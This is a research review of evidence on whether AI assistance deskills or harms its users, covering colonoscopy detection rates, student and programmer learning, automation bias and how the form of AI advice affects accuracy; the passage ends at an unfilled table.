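In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

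Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those on days without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were well past the learning stage, as each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

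The study had no comparison centres that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference. The researchers could not fully adjust for why patients had come for an examination, because they did not know the reason for 37% of them.

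Workload is a bigger worry. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each bowel inspection took.

The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, but that would not explain a low rate when the AI was on. Rushed examinations or patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rates both with and without the AI. Both rates could also fall if doctors moved the camera less thoroughly, because the software can only mark what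 the camera shows.

If the loss is real, it could make AI look more helpful than it is. Someone who looked only at the second period would see a detection rate of 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, and would credit the AI with a gain of about three points. Budzyń and colleagues think this may explain some of the benefit reported in randomised trials of such software.

The results for individual doctors are too imprecise to show much about who lost most. Doctors did an average of about 42 examinations before and 34 after, which gives one doctor's change a standard error of about 10 points. Most doctors' rates fell, and four rose. But if every doctor's true rate had fallen by exactly six points, four or five of the 19 would still have appeared to improve by chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be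 regression to the mean.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer a more benign explanation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. This becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. In a reply printed alongside, Budzyń and colleagues say their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

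### Two studies that found no decline

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

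Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a drop of up to about five percentage points. The table gives each doctor's results, with a rough 95% margin of error for each change.

| Experienced doctor | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) | Change from before to after (points) | Margin of error (points) |
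|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1 | 34.3 | 28.5 | −7.6 | ±8 |
| 2 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 38.3 | +1.0 | ±14 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 | −2.2 | ±8 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 20.5 | 25.1 | −3.5 | ±7 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | +13.4 | ±15 |
| 6 | 29.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 | +1.8 | ±8 |

Pedersen and colleagues describe six of the 13 doctors as deskilled and five as upskilled. But no doctor's measured change exceeds its margin of error, and the 13 changes vary about as much as they would if nobody's skill had changed.

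The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterward. The first and last figures are not significantly different. But these doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the final phase, and they might have improved more in that time without AI. The trial can't rule this out because it had no control group.

The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

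*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) counts against that explanation. The study followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better even when working without it, and weaker ones stayed about the same. Regression to the mean can't explain the good doctors' improvement, because it would have pulled their results down. But the study had no group without any exposure to AI, and as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out, the research team included developers of the software.

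The Japanese data also raise a possible concern about how doctors perform while using AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. The patients in the two sets of rooms may also have differed, even though the researchers tried to match them.

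### Students and programmers who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school maths students in Turkey. Some practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

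During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that never had AI. These are relative changes, not percentage points. Students with the guarded tutor largely avoided this loss, but their advantage in practice did not lead to better exam results. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version, suggests that students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

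These averages don't show whether weaker students lost more. Weaker students may have copied more answers, but stronger ones may have had more to gain from solving the problems themselves.

Shen and Tamkin tested whether the same thing happens to people who learn at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

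The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

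In both experiments, the AI did part of the work that people would otherwise have learned from. AI assistance doesn't always have to replace that work. The Minnesota law students who used Gemini early on later wrote better memos without it, though they still had the notes it had helped them write.

A third set of experiments suggests that people may also stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of problems, some with help from GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning for the last three.

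| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI (%) | Solved alone, never had AI (%) | Skipped after using AI (%) | Skipped, never had AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| 2: fractions | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a short test before they got the AI. The gap shrank to six points but remained significant, while the difference in how often people skipped problems was no longer significant.

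The participants had missed some practice, and they may have resented having to work without the AI, especially since their pay did not depend on correct answers. They would not have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the effect could have worn off within the hour.

### Who is most at risk?

The harm does not seem to depend on how junior the user is. Most of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had at least seven years' experience, and average quiz scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, although only four participants had less than four years. All the participants were beginners with the library used in the study. An expert who uses AI to learn something new may therefore learn as little as a novice would.

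The evidence is weaker for experts who stop practising a skill they already have, because the Polish study was not randomised and the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but Budzyń and colleagues reported no such pattern.

People who hand the whole task to the AI seem to be the most vulnerable. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted 24 of them by how they used it.

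| Way of using the AI | Programmers | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |

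The 12 programmers in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. The researchers randomly assigned only access to the AI, and the programmers chose how to use it, so this result doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes between assigned access and chosen use in its review of learning studies.

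Suppose, as an extreme case, that those 12 were simply the better half of the AI group. Based on the spread of scores, the better half of the programmers without AI would have averaged about 84%, and the weaker half about 50%. The two halves of the AI group averaged 69% and 33%. On that assumption, the AI lowered both halves' scores by about the same amount, and how they used it made no difference.

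Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows that this kind of sorting happens. Among people with AI, those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who ignored it solved 89%. People who never had access solved 77%. Those who ignored the AI had practised in the same way as the group without access, so their 12-point lead must come from differences between the people in the two groups, or from luck. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but it measured skill only crudely because it had just three easy problems.

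The best evidence that handing the task to the AI causes the loss comes from the Turkish classrooms, because students there did not choose whether they used the plain chatbot or the guarded tutor. Students learned less when the AI would give them the answers, and the loss largely disappeared when it would not. A similar experiment with programmers could randomly assign some of them an assistant that explains the library but does not write code.

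## Which traits of a user predict harm?

Several traits predict how readily someone accepts an AI's advice, but researchers have not found one that reliably predicts who will do worse with an AI than without it. They have studied expertise the most. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. AI improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts in nine of the studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two.

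These counts show who gained more, but not whether AI harmed either group. A study listed as "about equally" may have been too small to detect a difference. Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4, one of the nine, had only 50 physicians.

### Why studies of expertise disagree

Most of the reviewed studies defined experts by their years of experience or level of training. Neither is the same as skill, since a radiologist with 20 years of experience may read X-rays no better than one with five. Suppose skill has a correlation of −0.5 with the effect of assistance, and years of experience have a correlation of 0.3 with skill. If experience matters only through skill, its correlation with the effect of assistance is −0.15. A study would need about 350 people to have a good chance of detecting that, but the median study in the review had 86.

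Test scores measure skill more directly than years of experience or rank do but, unlike them, are subject to regression to the mean. The table compares findings from several fields.

| Task | Measure of expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Years of experience | No clear link with the effect of AI |
| Chest X-rays | Accuracy on separate cases | No clear link |
| Mammograms | Accuracy on the same cases | Best readers lost on hard cancers, perhaps through regression to the mean |
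| Law exams | Exam score without AI | Top students lost, perhaps for the same reason |
| Forecasting | Short test on separate questions | No clear link |
| Running a business in Kenya | Past business results | Weaker entrepreneurs lost |

Of the three losses in the table, the Kenyan one is the most trustworthy, because it comes from a randomised trial.

Experts may still be better at resisting bad advice. Of the ten studies in the review that looked at how clinicians responded to the AI, five found that experts agreed with it less often than non-experts, and five found no clear difference. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues argue that this caution is broadly appropriate, since experts also have less to gain from AI.

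But assistance can still harm experts overall, even though they follow wrong advice less often. Under the odds condition given earlier, assistance harms a user when her harmful-switch rate divided by her helpful-switch rate (f/h) exceeds the AI's odds of being right divided by her own. The table below uses the same invented expert and novice, who are right 90% and 60% of the time alone. It adds a second AI, which is right only half the time but makes mistakes that an expert easily recognises.

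| User and AI | f/h | Harm begins when f/h exceeds | Effect of assistance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, AI right 80% of the time | 0.75 | 0.44 | −2.2 |
| Novice, AI right 80% of the time | 0.83 | 2.67 | +13.2 |
| Expert, AI right 50% of the time | 0.05 | 0.11 | +1.1 |
| Novice, AI right 50% of the time | 0.83 | 0.67 | −3.0 |

The first AI harms experts, who would have answered many questions correctly without it and can't easily spot its errors, while the second harms novices, who accept bad advice almost as readily as good advice. Two studies that used different AI systems could therefore reach opposite conclusions about expertise and both be correct.

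### Agreement is not harm

Trust in AI probably makes people accept more good advice and more bad advice. If it raises h and f in the same proportion, f/h stays the same, so the direction of the effect does too. A user who accepts both kinds of advice twice as often gets twice the gain or twice the loss. A trait can make AI harmful to a user who would otherwise benefit only if it raises f relative to h or changes how well she does alone. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes a similar point about people who strongly resist AI, who avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections.

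The next table covers other traits, along with two working conditions that may matter as much as anything about the person.

| Trait or condition | Agreement with the AI | Acceptance of wrong advice | Net loss compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in AI | More | More | Not shown |
| More confidence in one's own answer | Less | Less | Not shown |
| More liking for effortful thought | Less use of the AI | Mixed results | Not shown |
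| More knowledge of AI | Rises, then falls | No clear link | Not shown |
| Time pressure | Usually more | Usually more | No sign of one |
| An evaluator who can see reliance on AI | Less | Not reported | Not shown |

The last column is nearly empty because few researchers have tested for a net loss. Eleven studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured clinicians' attitudes before they used the AI, such as trust in it or confidence in themselves. These attitudes generally predicted whether clinicians accepted the AI's recommendations, but none of the eleven studies tested whether the attitudes predicted performance.

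### Trust and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) describes three experiments with nearly 1,300 people on cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer without thinking it through. Participants solved seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

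Participants with AI could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and adopted about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them.

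The wrong answers did harm, but the chatbot still helped overall. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot solved about 51%, five points more than people without it. If people had responded to the chatbot the same way whatever its accuracy, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the puzzles to lower their average score.

People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. Across the three experiments, their results also depended more on whether the chatbot's advice was right. This is consistent with trust simply strengthening the AI's influence, whether its advice is right or wrong.

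The second experiment gives a rough idea of the net result. People who consulted the chatbot at least twice trusted AI considerably more than those who consulted it once or never. With no time limit, the frequent users solved 80.0% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, or about 50% overall. The others solved 51.5%. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, then, the more trusting group did about as well as the less trusting one. (People chose how often to consult it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.)

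Shaw and Nave measured trust only after the puzzles. Some people may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it, which would make trust look like a better predictor than it is.

### Thinking style and confidence

In the pooled data, people who scored higher on need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thought, were less affected by whether the chatbot was right or wrong. So were people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute test.

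Neither result shows that these people benefited more from AI. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not clearly less likely to adopt its answer. They may also have been better at the puzzles to begin with. If so, they had more correct answers that bad advice could change, which could offset some of the advantage of resisting it.

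*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports no significant link between need for cognition and following flawed advice. Its personality measures were crude, with only four questions on need for cognition. The paper also treats a correlation of −0.31 as borderline, which is puzzling because it would be highly significant at the study's sample size.

Confidence in one's own answer predicts agreement with AI more consistently. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants were about 5 percentage points less likely to rely on the AI's advice for every 10 points of confidence on a 100-point scale. Older participants also relied on the AI less, by about a third of a percentage point for each year of age.

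In medicine, Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which less confident clinicians switched to the AI's answer more often, and one in which more confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. But ignoring the AI helps only people whose confidence is justified. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which asked people to estimate how many of their answers were right, argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

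AI can also make confidence a worse guide. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave people more wrong answers. Consulting an AI may itself make a person feel sure, so researchers who want to use confidence as a predictor should measure it before people use the AI.

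### Does knowing about AI help?

People who know more about AI may not always use it better. In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

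Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. The chance rose to 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But they counted all changes of answer, including helpful ones, so these figures measure agreement with the AI rather than harm. The fall to 16% also depends on relatively few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions testing knowledge of AI correctly.

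Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier experiment who had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. The AI was wrong in about half of these rounds, so the cadets followed roughly 8% of its wrong recommendations and the comparison group roughly 18%.

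Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, because cadets "rejected" it in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably don't measure reluctance. The public's figure is based on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the number of easy rounds in which this group would have seen any AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). That total must include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right from the start and had no reason to change her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

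The same figures suggest that, if exactly half of the advice was right, the public made about 80 helpful switches and 143 harmful ones, which would lower their accuracy by about four percentage points. The cadets made about 30 helpful switches and 20 harmful ones, so their accuracy would have stayed about the same. On a question with two possible answers, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it is not surprising that following it made the public less accurate.

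The comparison doesn't show that AI training protected the cadets, because they took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were much better at the task. They answered 77% of practice questions correctly, while the public answered 52% correctly, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores. But in the same analysis, neither a person's background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted whether they followed wrong advice, which makes training a less convincing explanation.

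The medical evidence is not encouraging either. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which knowledge of AI had no effect on performance and another in which it was associated with worse performance. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled physicians despite their 20 hours of AI training.

### Time pressure, tiredness and rewards

Time pressure often makes people rely more on AI, but it also makes them worse at working without it, so AI may help them more. The 2023 time-pressure experiments show this. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, using a set of rules for each alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the second experiment, some of the 316 participants saw timers and were urged to take no more than a minute for each alien.

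Among those who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, the timers raised the share of flawed recommendations that people followed from 41% to 59%. Someone who measured only this would conclude that time pressure makes AI more dangerous. But the timers lowered the average score from 66% to 51% for people without AI, and only from 77% to 74% for people with it. The effect of assistance therefore rose from 11 points to 23. (The difference between the two could still be due to chance, mainly because the groups without AI were small.)

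Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment. In their third, they tested a payment of 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, combined with immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. The table compares puzzles with and without access to the chatbot.

| Condition | Solved without AI (%) | Solved with AI (%) | Effect of assistance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
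| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9 | 51.9 | +5.0 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 38.9 | +6.3 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 49.6 | +7.2 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 63.3 | −0.9 |

Time pressure again made people worse with and without AI, but it didn't shrink the AI's benefit. One of the medical studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed found something similar. Time limits made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone, but those with AI relied on it and did as well as clinicians without a time limit.

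The last two rows may seem surprising because the chatbot's average benefit disappeared even though rewards and feedback made people much better at handling bad advice. People who received them rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The benefit disappeared because rewards and feedback improved unassisted performance more than assisted performance. This pattern is only suggestive, since each figure for unassisted performance rests on just one puzzle per person and each effect has a margin of error of about seven points. But it fits the odds condition, under which people who do better alone have to be more selective about advice to gain anything from it.

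These results all come from AI systems that were right at least half the time. A less accurate AI could do a hurried user a lot of harm, because she would have less time to notice its mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts moved 54% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's under time pressure, compared with 48% without it. The increase is small, but as noted earlier, their bad switches were also further from the truth under time pressure.

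Tiredness could work similarly. Schwarcz blamed it for strong law memos getting worse when students revised them with Gemini, but that trial didn't compare tired students with rested ones. To test this, researchers would need to vary tiredness and include people working without AI, since tired people also make more mistakes on their own.

### Fear of being seen to rely on AI

People may also ignore good advice because they worry about how relying on it will look. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 freelance workers to categorize images with help from an AI. A human resources specialist would evaluate the workers, and 30% would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

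Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when a specialist could not see how much they relied on the AI, and in 26.2% when the specialist could. Their final accuracy was 79.1% when their reliance was hidden and 76.4% when it was visible. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing which advice to accept.

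This loss is relative to using AI in private, and no group worked without AI. The workers almost certainly still benefited from it. Making 4.3 fewer switches per 100 cases led to 2.7 fewer right answers. If their remaining 26.2 switches were equally useful on average, the AI still added about 16 percentage points to their accuracy.

The workers' fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked some of them to evaluate others, they penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on choosing accurate colleagues. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good records didn't make them more willing to use the AI.

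### Is automation bias a stable trait?

If some people are prone to automation bias whatever the task, an employer could test for it once and give those people extra protection. If the bias depends mostly on the situation, a test on one task would be a poor predictor of how someone will behave on another.

There is some evidence that the tendency to follow flawed advice is stable over a few minutes. In the second alien experiment, the researchers split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed flawed advice in the first ten minutes, and again by how often they did so in the last ten. Judging by the reported test statistics, roughly two thirds of people were in the same group both times, compared with the half expected by chance.

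Some of that consistency may come from the experiment rather than from personality. The analysis combined people who saw the AI's advice before deciding with people who saw it afterward. Under time pressure, the first group followed flawed advice more often, so the timing of the advice could have kept some people in the same category throughout. People who found the rules difficult may also have relied on the AI in both halves, and might not do so on a task they understood better.

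The first alien experiment suggests that even a small change in conditions can affect whether people's early reliance on flawed advice predicts their later reliance. Participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Reliance in the first shift predicted reliance in the other three when the first shift had timers but not when it had none, though the latter comparison included only 41 people.

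None of these experiments tested the same people on another day or a different task, so they can't show whether someone who defers to an AI today will do so next month, or whether a doctor who follows bad advice about X-rays would also follow it about prescriptions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

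A proper test would measure each person's harmful-switch rate on two different tasks, some weeks apart, with many cases in which the AI contradicts a right answer. Suppose that people switch to the AI's wrong answer in 30% of these cases on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between people, and that each person's true rate is exactly the same on both tasks. With 12 such cases per task, chance would hold the correlation between the two measured rates to about 0.6. With 40 cases per task, the correlation would be above 0.8, and a much lower one would be good evidence that automation bias depends on the situation.

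## How does the form of the AI's answer affect who is harmed?

An AI can give the same advice as an answer alone, with an explanation, with a stated level of confidence or as an instruction, either before or after the user has decided for herself. These choices clearly affect how often people follow the advice. It is much less clear whether they affect which users do worse with AI than without it, because most experiments compare one form of advice with another and report only averages. Chatbots complicate this further because two people with the same problem may get different advice.

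### Verdicts and explanations

An explanation should help protect users from a wrong answer, because it can reveal faulty reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, who judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with it, including three in which the AI's predictions were systematically biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table shows how accuracy changed from the unassisted baseline of 73.0%.

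| Predictions | Without explanations (points) | With explanations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations did not significantly reduce these losses, which are measured relative to working without AI. The difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased AI's explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

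On these figures, the AI would lower average accuracy if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased in this way, or about 33% if it also gave explanations. The difference between those two thresholds could be due to chance. Each clinician saw only three biased cases, so the experiment also can't show which clinicians lost the most accuracy.

Other experiments have found equally modest effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's verdict, and 88.5% with the verdict and a map of the image areas behind it. Of 13 medical studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect, and two found that they made it worse.

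Explanations may fail to reduce over-reliance partly because many are hard to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows a doctor where the AI found its evidence, but she still has to interpret that part of the image.

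An explanation can also come too late to help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solving visual puzzles saw the AI's prediction first and an explanation afterward. When the prediction was wrong, participants answered correctly about 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

### Does the type of explanation matter?

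Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested two types of explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that the researchers had written but attributed to an AI. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the image that supported the suggested diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of that condition for comparison.

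| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes (%) | Correct diagnoses with comparison images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Correct advice was more useful to physicians when it came with boxes than with comparison images. The formats differed only slightly when the advice was wrong, and that difference could be chance. If the advice were right three quarters of the time, physicians would average about 75% accuracy with boxes and 70% with comparison images. Physicians also accepted advice faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong, so boxes seem to have made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. Every physician got both advice and an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either format left anyone worse off than working alone.

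The best evidence on chatbot explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 written cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other three got GPT-4's answer as a short diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

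| Format | GPT-4 alone (%) | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short diagnosis | 75 | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | 65 (first choice) | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80 | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning looks much the best, possibly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned this way. Its first choice was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 13 when it gave a list. Each case is worth five points, so the three extra correct answers could account for the whole 9.7-point gap between the two groups of radiologists.

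Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the answer's format from the effect of its correctness. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this second test leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

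The list did seem to make wrong advice more persuasive. When GPT-4's first choice and its justification were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80% of the time with a list, compared with about 30% in the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can falsely seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats, so some of the lists' errors may have been more plausible.

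In one analysis, which adjusted for how long radiologists took and how much they wrote, the list group did 4.8 points worse than the group without AI. This is weak evidence of harm because the format may have affected both time and length, and adjusting for effects of the format can distort the comparison.

The pattern was similar for radiologists with more and less experience, and for generalists and specialists, so there is no sign that the format changed which kind of radiologist did worse. But with only about 25 people per format, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

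### Stated confidence

An AI's confidence can help a user decide when to follow it, if the AI is more often right when it is more confident. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time overall. It says it is 90% sure on half of cases and 60% sure on the rest, and both figures are accurate. Two users follow it only when it says 90%. For simplicity, each user's accuracy when working alone is the same on both halves.

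| User | Alone (%) | With accurate confidence figures (%) | With random confidence figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80 | 85 | 77.5 |
| Novice | 55 | 72.5 | 65 |

If the AI's confidence figures are assigned at random, it is right only 75% of the time when it shows 90% confidence. Following it then lowers the expert's accuracy by 2.5 points but still raises the novice's by ten. A misleading confidence display can therefore harm the expert and not the novice, even if both respond to it in the same way.

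In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, the confidence figure was a random number from 65% to 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was right. It did not significantly affect how confident physicians were in their own diagnoses or how useful they found the advice, but it did affect which physicians did better with boxes than with comparison images. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low.

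This is one of the few results in which the best form of answer depended on the user, but it concerns who gained more from correct advice, not who was harmed. The researchers also drew tighter boxes for the high-confidence advice, so the boxes may have mattered more than the confidence number.

Even a sincere statement of doubt can lead people astray, as it did the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues.

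### Advice before or after the user decides

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for it or commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several of these designs with 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose the best replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

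The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Condition | All questions (%) | Questions where the AI was wrong (%) | Questions where the AI was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
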